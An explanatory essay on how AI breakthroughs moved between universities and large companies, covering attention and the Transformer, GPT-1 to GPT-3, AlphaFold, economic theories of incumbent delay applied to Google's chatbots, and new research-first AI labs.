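B's figure of 94 is already an extrapolation. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the largest runs in the study used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extended their curves nearly five orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. The total gain would be 485 times if the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller and 35,860 times if it were a quarter larger, even with the loss held at its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, calls the extrapolation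 heroic and adds that the dependence on scale may itself change with scale. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, and one of the study's simplifications probably understates the effect. The study treats mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two later studies, one that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

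Gundlach and his co-authors did not test better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, while better designs gave only a 3.7-fold gain. This is encouraging for small groups, which can filter text, although Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones. They also think the newer designs were valuable mainly because they made bigger runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down or running out of memory. Compute-equivalent gain largely does not measure that benefit.

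Large-scale methods may also dominate because growing budgets led developers to look for them, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests. If so, a field with fixed budgets might have found more methods that help developers of all sizes equally.

### From Montreal to the Transformer

Attention, the central operation in a Transformer, came from a university. In 2014, neural networks for translation used an encoder to compress the source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and a decoder to write the translation from that list. Long sentences did not fit well into the list. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gives the example of a doctor who may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The older network's French translation meant "based on his state of health".

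Dzmitry Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen, and Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were in Montreal. They kept a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for each source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the network scores every source word for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight of source word j when the network writes word i, and cᵢ is the summary it uses to write that word. The network learns the scoring together with its other parameters.

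On a test of English–French translation, adding attention to a neural network raised its score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Longer training brought it to 28.5. Moses, a conventional system, scored 33.3, and the new network beat it only on sentences without rare words. Training the best model took 252 hours and, if it ran on a single graphics card of the listed type, used at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the funding came from Canadian public bodies. This first demonstration worked well enough to interest other researchers, but the network wasn't ready to replace the system in use.

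Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which removed the recurrence that Bahdanau and his co-authors had kept in their encoder and decoder. A recurrent network processes words in order, so it cannot start on the fiftieth word before finishing the forty-ninth. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's eight authors, proposed doing without recurrence and letting the words of a sentence attend directly to one another. During training, the network can then process all the words at once, which suits a chip with thousands of small processors. But it must compare every word with every other, so the work grows with the square of the sentence's length.

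Other groups had already used self-attention, though usually with a recurrent network. For the Transformer, the Google team also borrowed residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, from Microsoft researchers, and LayerNorm from researchers in Toronto. The team added several attention calculations side by side in each layer and a signal that marks each word's position. Noam Shazeer proposed both, along with a way to keep the attention scores from growing too large.

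The largest model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German, against 26.4 for the best earlier combination of models, and used less than a third of the compute. The run took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at most about five times as much as Bahdanau's. Google mainly contributed an idea and a great deal of engineering. According to the paper's contribution note, Niki Parmar built and tuned "countless model variants", and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, who was a student at Toronto, replaced the team's software with a faster library. A university could have paid for the final run, but it would have had more trouble keeping eight people on one project through so many failed variants.

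### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI then took the Transformer much further than Google had in 2017. While working on GPT-1, its researchers noticed an early sign that larger models would be useful. They used the model to classify film reviews without training it for the task, by adding the word "very" to a review and checking whether the model rated "positive" or "negative" as the more likely next word. This method was right about 80% of the time. OpenAI reported that results on tasks the model hadn't been trained for improved steadily as it got better at predicting text.

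| Model | Parameters | Training text | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | About 5 GB | 8 GPUs for a month |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 GB | 32 Google TPU chips for a week |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 570 GB of filtered web text, plus books and Wikipedia | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP on a Microsoft cluster |

A university could still have afforded to train GPT-2. The training run cost about $43,000 at the time, according to an estimate by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026). GPT-3 was beyond a university's means, as it used nearly 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1.

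*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has the same architecture as GPT-2, except that some layers limit which words can attend to which. But people could use GPT-3 differently. With few-shot learning, a user puts a handful of worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, without any adjustment to its parameters. GPT-1 had needed further training for most tasks, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this few-shot ability.

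One test result in the GPT-3 paper resembles the example of the two laboratories. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%, well above the previous record of 68%. The same method lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's smallest model, with 125 million parameters, by almost 20 points. A group that could afford only the small model would reasonably have concluded that examples in the prompt reduce accuracy.

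GPT-3 didn't get the best score on every test. On questions that people had typed into Google, it answered 30% correctly, while a much smaller Google model trained for the task got 37%. Other researchers had looked at the same trend and argued that the field needed a different approach, because a recent doubling in model size had added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA.

OpenAI had evidence to support its bet. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had measured how loss fell with scale in smaller models and predicted that a giant one would continue to improve. Brown and his co-authors trained models of eight sizes to test the prediction, and the loss stayed close to the predicted curve. This was a new idea, or at least new evidence, about what a known design would do.

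The engineering was also hard. The team reduced 45 terabytes of web text to 570 gigabytes by filtering it with a program trained to recognise good writing and then removing near-duplicates. It had to split the model across many GPUs because no single GPU could hold it. Six of the paper's 31 authors worked on making OpenAI's clusters run the largest models efficiently. A bug in the program meant to remove test questions from the training text left some in, and by the time the team found it, retraining would have been too expensive. In *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a 2021 report on a workshop about GPT-3, one participant compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills.

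Most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from compute and the engineering needed to use it. OpenAI used its compute rather wastefully, training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. That is fewer than two per parameter, while the Chinchilla study later recommended about 20.

### Why DeepMind did not build it

DeepMind could use Alphabet's computers, and its sister laboratory had invented the Transformer. DeepMind had also already spent heavily on systems that played Go and the video game StarCraft. So it could have built something like GPT-3 first, and a lack of money or talent doesn't explain why it didn't.

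*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, by a former employee, gives an organisational explanation. DeepMind's great successes had clear targets, such as beating a champion or predicting a protein's shape. Nobody could say in advance what score would make a language model a success, or how long it would have to train first. Most of the work was building systems, which academic reviewers tend to dismiss as "just engineering". A laboratory that judges itself by papers in leading journals will hesitate to put its best people on such a project. OpenAI had fewer researchers with conventional academic careers, and in 2019 many people thought it lacked a clear focus, so it had more to gain from a large gamble.

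Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also had scientific doubts, which he describes in Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. He had thought that a system needed some experience of the world to understand what words refer to, but he came to believe that language models pick this up indirectly from people who have that experience. He had also thought that the range of possible human behaviour was close to infinite, so most of it would fall outside any collection of text.

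Both accounts come from people who already knew how GPT-3 turned out, and that hindsight makes the decision look more like a mistake than it did in 2019. But the accounts are consistent with what DeepMind did next. In December 2021 it announced Gopher, its first very large language model, with 280 billion parameters (Kahn, 2021, *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*). The Chinchilla work followed within months, and produced a model a quarter of Gopher's size that did better with the same compute. DeepMind could evidently do this kind of research once it considered the work worthwhile.

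### Protein structure before AlphaFold

DeepMind's best-known scientific result, predicting the shapes of proteins, grew out of decades of university research. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested prediction programs every two years on proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published.

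CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A program with percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 would score about 84. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, considers a score of 90 roughly as good as an experimental result. On the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure, the best programs scored around 40 or below for a decade.

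Researchers made progress by using evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. By comparing the same protein in many species, researchers can find pairs that tend to change together and guess that they are in contact. But if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch. Around 2010, several academic groups developed statistical methods to separate direct contacts from these indirect ones.

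Jinbo Xu's group at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago improved on this with deep learning. It treated the table of all possible pairs as an image and picked out the contacts with a residual network, a type that Microsoft researchers had developed for photographs. In a 2017 paper, the group tested its most confident predictions for pairs far apart on the chain, taking as many for each protein as the protein had amino acids. On average 47% were right, compared with 30% for the winner of an earlier CASP and 21% for a purely statistical method. The network could learn the patterns that contacts form, so it did not have to predict each pair separately.

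Xu then moved from contacts to distances, which carry much more information than a yes or no about contact. In a 2019 paper, his group reported correct folds for 21 of 37 hard proteins from the 2016 contest, where the best entrant had managed 11. The comparison slightly favors Xu's method, because the group ran it after the contest. The group used a computer with 20 processors for up to four hours, so the method clearly didn't require a large company's computers.

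### AlphaFold and the academic reply

DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its program, AlphaFold, also predicted distances with a residual network, but a much deeper one than Xu's. It turned the predictions into a smooth function that was lowest when the protein's shape matched them, then adjusted the shape step by step to lower the function's value. AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best group. Its median GDT on such targets was just under 60.

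Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard who worked on the same problem, wrote a widely read blog post about the result a few days later. He estimated that the field had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. He stressed that the main ingredients had come from academia, and that Xu had been working on distances at the same time. He was troubled that about ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of academic groups with perhaps hundreds of researchers.

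AlQuraishi blamed the way universities organise research. Academic groups compete for credit, so they have reason to keep their best ideas to themselves until the next contest, and each has to do its own programming with a few students. DeepMind could put biologists, machine-learning researchers and professional programmers on one team and try ideas quickly. He was harsher about the drug companies, which had far more to gain from solving the problem than Alphabet and had let an outsider overtake them.

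Academics caught up with this version of AlphaFold within about a year. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its collaborators built trRosetta, a program that predicted the relative orientation of amino acids as well as their distance. In their tests on the proteins from the 2018 contest, it did better than AlphaFold. DeepMind might well have lost its lead if it had merely built a bigger version of its program for the next contest.

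DeepMind redesigned the system instead. AlphaFold 2 uses attention to pass information back and forth between the comparison of species and the table of pairs, so that each helps correct the other. It outputs the position of every atom without a separate folding step, and feeds its answer back in several times to refine it. John Jumper, who led the work, had written his doctorate at the University of Chicago on protein simulation. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. CASP also ranks entrants by how far they beat the average. DeepMind scored 244 on this measure, and Baker's group came second with 91.

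Compute was a relatively small part of what DeepMind brought to AlphaFold 2. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, which would be at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a fortieth of what was used to train GPT-3. This excludes failed experiments, which may have used far more compute and which a university would have struggled to pay for. DeepMind trained the model mainly on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive.

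DeepMind tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time. No single part explained the result, so a competitor could not have caught up by copying just one. The larger team probably helped most by developing many interacting parts together and testing them as a whole.

Baker's group started building a similar system as soon as DeepMind had given a short talk about its own at the contest. Minkyung Baek led the work on this system, RoseTTAFold, which handles the sequence, the pairwise distances and the three-dimensional coordinates in three connected tracks. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but better than anything else in the 2020 contest. The two groups published their papers on the same day in July 2021, and DeepMind released its code. AlQuraishi's group, by then at Columbia University, later trained OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2, from scratch and matched the original's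 accuracy. So academics could build such a system once they knew it was possible and roughly how it worked.

### Did the larger developers only scale?

If a large developer "only scaled" other people's work, a bigger version of the earlier system would have done as well. This is mostly true of GPT-3, which is almost exactly a bigger version of GPT-2. Even so, saying that OpenAI only scaled GPT-2 is unfair to the engineers and ignores how uncertain the result was beforehand.

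A bigger ULMFiT, which was an LSTM, would not have been enough to match GPT-3. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves hold at GPT-3's scale, an LSTM would have needed hundreds or thousands of times as much compute to predict text equally well, though nobody has tested the curves anywhere near that far. An LSTM also has to process text in order, so training would have been very slow even with unlimited chips. Scaling worked because Google had first developed the transformer, which built on attention, an idea from Montreal.

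The claim fails most clearly for AlphaFold 2. There was no obvious way to reach a score of 92 by enlarging the 2018 methods, and DeepMind succeeded by replacing most of its program. Academics had supplied the evolutionary signal, the data and the first deep networks for the problem, but much of the final design was new.

The richest organisation also did not always lead in scaling. OpenAI had less money and fewer computers than Google when it trained GPT-1 on one machine, and it later built GPT-3 with Microsoft's help. Google had developed the Transformer, had the chips to train it and, by early 2020, had built a large chatbot that it had not released.

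## Why a company that holds the lead may not use it

In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot it considered better than any other, but decided not to release it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost three years later, and Google then took less than four months to launch a rival service. Google already had the researchers, the computers and a working system, so something else must have held it back. Economists and management scholars have several explanations for such delays in older industries, although one well-known theory implies that an established firm should move first.

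### The replacement effect

Suppose an established firm earns 100 a year from its product, and a new product would earn 120 but leave the old one worthless. The established firm would gain only 20 a year by introducing it, while a newcomer would gain the full 120. If development costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the newcomer has good reason to go ahead and the established firm doesn't. Economists call this the replacement effect.

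Kenneth Arrow worked out the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) for inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. Suppose customers buy 30 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 10 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 20, selling 10 units and earning 100. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 8, the monopolist can charge 19, sell 11 units and earn 121, a gain of 21.

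In a competitive industry, the price starts at 10 and customers buy 20 units. An outside inventor can charge producers a royalty of up to 2 per unit, which brings in 40. Producers would go back to the old method if the royalty were any higher, so the inventor can't get the whole 121, but 40 is still nearly twice what the monopolist would gain.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything for its market. He regarded a firm as closer to a competitive one if others could enter with their own inventions. His assumption does not fit Google. An American court ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, but nothing prevented OpenAI from building a chatbot.

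When the old product stays on sale, a monopolist can instead have the stronger incentive to innovate, according to *Product Innovation Incentives*. A monopolist that sells both products can set their prices together, whereas two separate firms would undercut each other. The result holds only if the new product is the better one and some other conditions are met.

### When a newcomer threatens to enter

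Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied to this argument in 1982. If a newcomer is about to enter, the established firm can't count on keeping its 100. Suppose that after entry the newcomer would earn 50 and the established firm 40. If the established firm introduces the new product first, it keeps the market and earns 120, so being first is worth 120 − 40 = 80 to it. Entry is worth only 50 to the newcomer, so the established firm will spend more to be first.

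In general, the established firm has more at stake when

M > E + N

where M is the profit of a firm that has the whole market, E the established firm's profit after entry, and N the newcomer's. This usually holds, because competition lowers prices and two rivals together earn less than a monopolist. If the new product would wipe out the old one, however, E is 0 and N equals M, so the two firms have the same amount at stake.

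Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a firm knows what its research spending will buy. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in such models even a tiny head start keeps a rival out. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) made the outcome of research uncertain and got the opposite result, with the established firm investing less than the challenger.

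One reason is that the established firm keeps earning its 100 a year until somebody succeeds. If the winner will earn 120 a year, the newcomer loses 10 by delaying its own research a month, while the established firm loses less than 2.

The reply also assumes that patents let the winner of the race shut out the loser, and that the loser can't sell what it invents. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if firms can trade patents, the more efficient researcher always wins the race. An established firm can then let a newcomer do the inventing and buy the result. Hire-and-license deals in AI are roughly equivalent.

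For chatbots, all of these assumptions favour delay. Nobody knew whether the public would want a chatbot, Google's patent on the Transformer did not keep competitors out, and Google was rich enough to buy technology later.

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami 2013, a draft of a study published in 2017) estimated the strength of the replacement effect by fitting an economic model to data on hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals and could innovate more cheaply than newcomers, but they still innovated later. Fear of losing sales of their existing drives explained at least 51% of the gap. The estimate depends on the model correctly predicting what the firms would otherwise have done.

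### Customers who want something else

*The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) explains delays in the same industry without assuming that firms wanted to protect old profits. Christensen compiled the specifications of every disk drive sold between 1975 and 1994. He found that established firms had led every change that gave their existing customers a better drive, although he had expected to find that leading firms failed because the technology changed too fast for them. IBM and its main rivals each spent more than $100 million developing one new kind of read-write head.

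The same firms failed when drives became smaller, although the smaller drives were technically simple and used parts that anyone could buy. The 1981 models show why the firms' customers did not want the smaller drives.

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
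| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |
| Price | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Makers of minicomputers, the main buyers of 8-inch drives, had no use for a drive that held a sixth as much and cost four times as much per megabyte. Makers of the new desktop computers wanted one that was small, light and cheap. Christensen called this kind of product "disruptive". He used "sustaining" for products that improve on what existing customers already value. According to Harvard Business Review's *The Other Disruption* (2016), mainstream customers usually reject a disruptive product until it becomes good enough for them. By then the newcomer has learned how to make it.

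Of the 17 firms that made disk drives in 1976, all but IBM's operation had failed or been bought by 1995. But 129 more firms entered during those years, and 109 of them also failed. A new technology can hurt established firms and still leave any given newcomer likely to fail.

### An organisation built around the old design

A firm can also fail because its staff are organised to build the old product. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together. A company that makes large ceiling fans will have a motor group and a blade group that have learned what they need to tell each other. A small portable fan has much the same parts, but they affect one another in new ways. The groups may keep discussing the wrong things until they find that the new fan doesn't work properly.

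Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. They collected data on sales and research spending for every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Manufacturers rearranged the basic design four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead. However, Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the problem.

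In the mid-1950s, for example, engineers at the American electronics company RCA built a portable radio with transistors instead of vacuum tubes. RCA knew how to make all the parts but saw little reason to sell what looked like an inferior radio. Sony, then a small Japanese company, used such radios to enter the American market, and RCA struggled to match them even though Sony licensed the technology from RCA.

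Schiffer (1991), in *The Portable Radio in American Life*, gives a more complicated history. RCA showed an experimental transistor portable to the trade in late 1952 and sent a circuit diagram to the companies that licensed its patents. Sony licensed the transistor itself from AT&T. By mid-1957, every viable American radio company was making transistor portables, before Sony sold its first one in the United States later that year.

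American companies were much slower to make a radio that fitted in a shirt pocket. Texas Instruments designed one in 1954 and offered it to every major American radio maker, but none wanted it. Most were working on larger transistor sets. A tiny radio sounded tinny, and they worried that customers would treat it as a toy. A small firm in Indianapolis eventually produced the radio and sold nearly 100,000 in the first year.

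The main customers turned out to be teenagers, who wanted to listen to rock and roll away from their parents and cared less about sound quality. Imports of Japanese transistor portables rose from about 100,000 in 1957 to more than six million in 1959, nearly all of them pocket-sized. Low wages also helped, since Japanese labour cost about a seventh as much as American labour. Sony, however, made no money in the United States for several years.

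On Schiffer's evidence, the case fits Christensen's account better than Henderson and Clark's. American engineers could rearrange the parts, but their managers didn't believe anyone would buy the result.

### Meena, LaMDA and the reasons Google gave

Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on public social media conversations. Its developers asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, but not whether it was true. When the two percentages were averaged, Meena scored 79%, the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku 56%, and humans 86%.

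In the announcement, Google said it would not release a public demonstration of the chatbot yet because it still had to deal with safety and bias. In May 2021 it presented a successor, LaMDA, with a conversation in which the program played the planet Pluto. Google also warned that language models could repeat prejudices, hateful speech and misleading information.

"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" followed in January 2022. It reported that enlarging the model made its conversation better but did much less for safety and factual accuracy. Training LaMDA on human ratings and letting it look things up improved both, but the model still fell short of people. In August Google let some members of the public try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks, such as breaking a goal into smaller steps.

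OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The company had already been selling access to its language models for two years and learned from how customers used them. ChatGPT made things up, but people still used it to draft letters, write code and do homework, and it gained a million users in five days.

At a meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. His explanation is weaker evidence than the earlier announcements because he gave it after ChatGPT had embarrassed the company, but it is consistent with them and came from someone who had a say in the decisions.

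Outsiders inferred from Alphabet's accounts that Google was protecting its search revenue, a motive its announcements did not mention. Search advertising brought in $162 billion in 2022, more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links. A chatbot also costs more to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in early 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

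So Google had a strong financial reason to hesitate. It is harder to establish whether Google acted on that reason, because a company is unlikely to announce that it is withholding a product to protect its profits.

Former employees mostly blame the organisation. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's inventors, recalls in the Financial Times' 2023 feature *Transformers* that Google "wanted to optimise for the existing products" and moved slowly. A Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives describes several layers of managers who had to approve an idea. In it, Illia Polosukhin, another inventor, says Google wouldn't move on anything smaller than a billion-dollar business.

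These memories should be treated with some caution. Polosukhin left Google in 2017, before Meena existed. Parmar stayed until 2021 and is a better witness, but by the time of the interview she was running a start-up and knew how well ChatGPT had done. The column's description of the Transformer as in "relative hibernation" at Google for years is also exaggerated. Google published BERT, a Transformer-based language model, 16 months after the original paper and was using it in search by the end of 2019.

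### Bard

ChatGPT's success changed Google's priorities within weeks. Managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022, and on 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA.

In Google's advertisement for Bard, the chatbot wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done so in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the press reported the error. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tested Bard had urged Google not to launch it.

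### Which explanation fits

Google adopted the Transformer quickly where it improved an existing product and slowly where it would have created a new one. Christensen found the same pattern among disk drive makers. In his terms, BERT was a sustaining change because it improved search for people who already used it. A chatbot was disruptive because it was worse than search at giving reliable answers, which searchers wanted most, and was most useful for other tasks. Disruptive products usually start in a small market, but ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users after two months.

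The replacement effect could also explain the delay, but two other cases suggest it wasn't the only cause. In May 2022 Google described Imagen, a program that generated images from text, but withheld it because of bias and possible misuse, even though Imagen didn't threaten any large Google business. Anthropic, which had no search business to protect, also held back its first version of Claude in 2022. Unlike lost search revenue, concern about safety or reputation can explain all three decisions.

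A company that followed Gilbert and Newbery's logic would have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Google responded only after the threat was obvious, which makes sense if its managers had thought a successful rival unlikely. ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI's staff too, so Google's managers weren't unusually bad at predicting it.

Henderson and Clark's theory better explains what happened after ChatGPT's release. A company can recognise a threat and still need years to reorganise. Xerox, another of their examples, took almost eight years to produce a competitive small copier and lost half its market share in the meantime. Google produced Bard in a few months because it already had LaMDA, but Bard was a poor product. To make a better one, Google had to combine its two main laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. In October 2024 it also moved its chatbot team into the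 combined laboratory.

Google may have been right to wait, though these theories leave little room for that possibility. It answers billions of searches a day, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean millions of false answers daily, many of them to people who trusted the company to get things right. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public version within days because it produced convincing nonsense. The reaction to the mistake in Bard's advertisement also supports Dean's point about reputation, since ChatGPT constantly made similar mistakes that did OpenAI little harm.

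This is a good argument for keeping chatbots out of search until they were more accurate, but a weaker one against a separate, clearly labelled experiment, which is how OpenAI presented ChatGPT. Google's limited test of LaMDA was a step in that direction, but it was too narrow for people to discover what a chatbot was good for. Google also released Bard before it had solved the problems it had cited as reasons to wait. The Advisor Perspectives column rightly points out that slowness can come from inertia as well as caution, and Google probably had some of both.

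### Google's return

Google took more than two years to catch up. It replaced LaMDA with a stronger model in May 2023 and introduced its Gemini models that December, but it kept making embarrassing mistakes. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it had produced historically absurd ones. That May, Google's search results included an AI summary with advice to put glue on pizza.

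Google's position improved in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in LMArena, a public ranking where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. That November, Gemini 3 did so well that Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" of his own at OpenAI. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led Artificial Analysis' ranking. Google has recovered the lead in systems more than once, though never for long. It hasn't recovered the lead in products, since ChatGPT still appears to have more regular users.

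Google's case counts against any general claim that established firms lose such transitions. Google was late, but it had its own chips, a lot of data, a strong research staff and enough search revenue to pay for several years of catching up. It could also offer Gemini to people who already used its search engine and phones. Most of the disk drive makers that failed had nothing comparable.

Google's recovery fits Christensen's narrower claim more easily. Once ChatGPT had shown what people wanted, developers competed to make the same kind of product more accurate and capable. That is a sustaining change, and established firms led every such change in his data. But the theory can then explain both Google's failure and its success, depending on when one decides the disruption ended, so it would be more convincing if someone had named that date in advance.

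Google's revenue from search advertising rose by more than a fifth in two years, to $198 billion in 2024, even though ChatGPT was available throughout and Google had begun to put AI-written answers above its links. Chatbots may still reduce that revenue. But if Google held LaMDA back to protect search, it gave OpenAI a head start for fear of a loss that had not appeared by the end of 2024.

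## How the lead moves back to smaller groups

Google lost people as well as time by moving slowly. By August 2023 all eight inventors of the Transformer had left the company, seven to found or co-found start-ups and one to join OpenAI. People who leave a large developer take much of its unwritten knowledge with them, which can help a smaller group take the lead. A smaller group can also take the lead by finding a cheaper method or by building on a model that a large company has already trained.

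### Founders who left Google and OpenAI

The researchers who introduced the Transformer left Google one by one over about six years, and none of the companies they started has built the best general model of its time. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Jakob Uszkoreit's company designs medicines, and Illia Polosukhin's switched from AI to blockchain software. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped start two AI companies, one after the other. Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, which attracted millions of users before he returned to Google.

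Anthropic's founders did much better. They included Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, whose measurements had persuaded OpenAI that a giant model would work. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, but the founders also knew what had gone wrong during the work and how to keep a very large training run going. They left at about the same time and kept working together, while each of the Transformer's inventors had to build a new team.

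In March 2024, three years after Anthropic was founded, its Claude 3 Opus model overtook GPT-4 in the LMArena ranking. By then Amazon and Google had committed about $6 billion to Anthropic, so it was no longer a small research group when it first had the leading system. Its founders had brought their knowledge from OpenAI, but they needed large companies' money to use it.

California makes such departures easier, because its courts generally won't enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor. The law still protects trade secrets, but former employees will remember which experiments failed.

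### New laboratories with little or nothing to sell

Investors now fund researchers who leave large companies, often before they have a product. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, cites a count of more than 40 research-first start-ups that had raised over $40 billion since 2024. A narrower count found 29 that had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories studied had anything to sell.

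| Laboratory | Founded | Money raised | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | At least $3 billion | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | At least $2 billion | A training service, a model and some research |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | About $1.2 billion | No product |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | None |

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, has published no research in more than two years, according to Rojas. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether its ideas are ahead of other developers'. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025 and then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, so other developers evidently valued its people.

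Among the smaller groups, Thinking Machines Lab has accomplished the most. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its main product, Tinker, lets researchers fine-tune models without managing the computers themselves. The company has also released a model called Inkling and published research, including a method for making a model give identical answers to identical requests. Its annual revenue run rate reportedly passed $100 million in September 2026, but Anthropic's was already about 650 times that in July. Two of the company's cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

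Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company with a couple of dozen staff, is looking for ways to train models on less data and to keep each chip busy with several kinds of work at once. Its valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in nine months, although it had no product or revenue. The rise reflects investors' hopes, and we can learn very little about the research from it.

Discovery Loop has the best-known founders. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals were all AI leaders at Google, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). They want to build AI that runs its own experiments in machine learning, science and engineering. The company had 43 people at the start of December, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), so its $1.2 billion seed round came to about $28 million per person. Much of the money will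 presumably go on computers.

Dean reports that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. He doesn't say how many succeeded or how large the improvements were. He also writes that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. A few companies have seen early results, but Discovery Loop had published none when he wrote.

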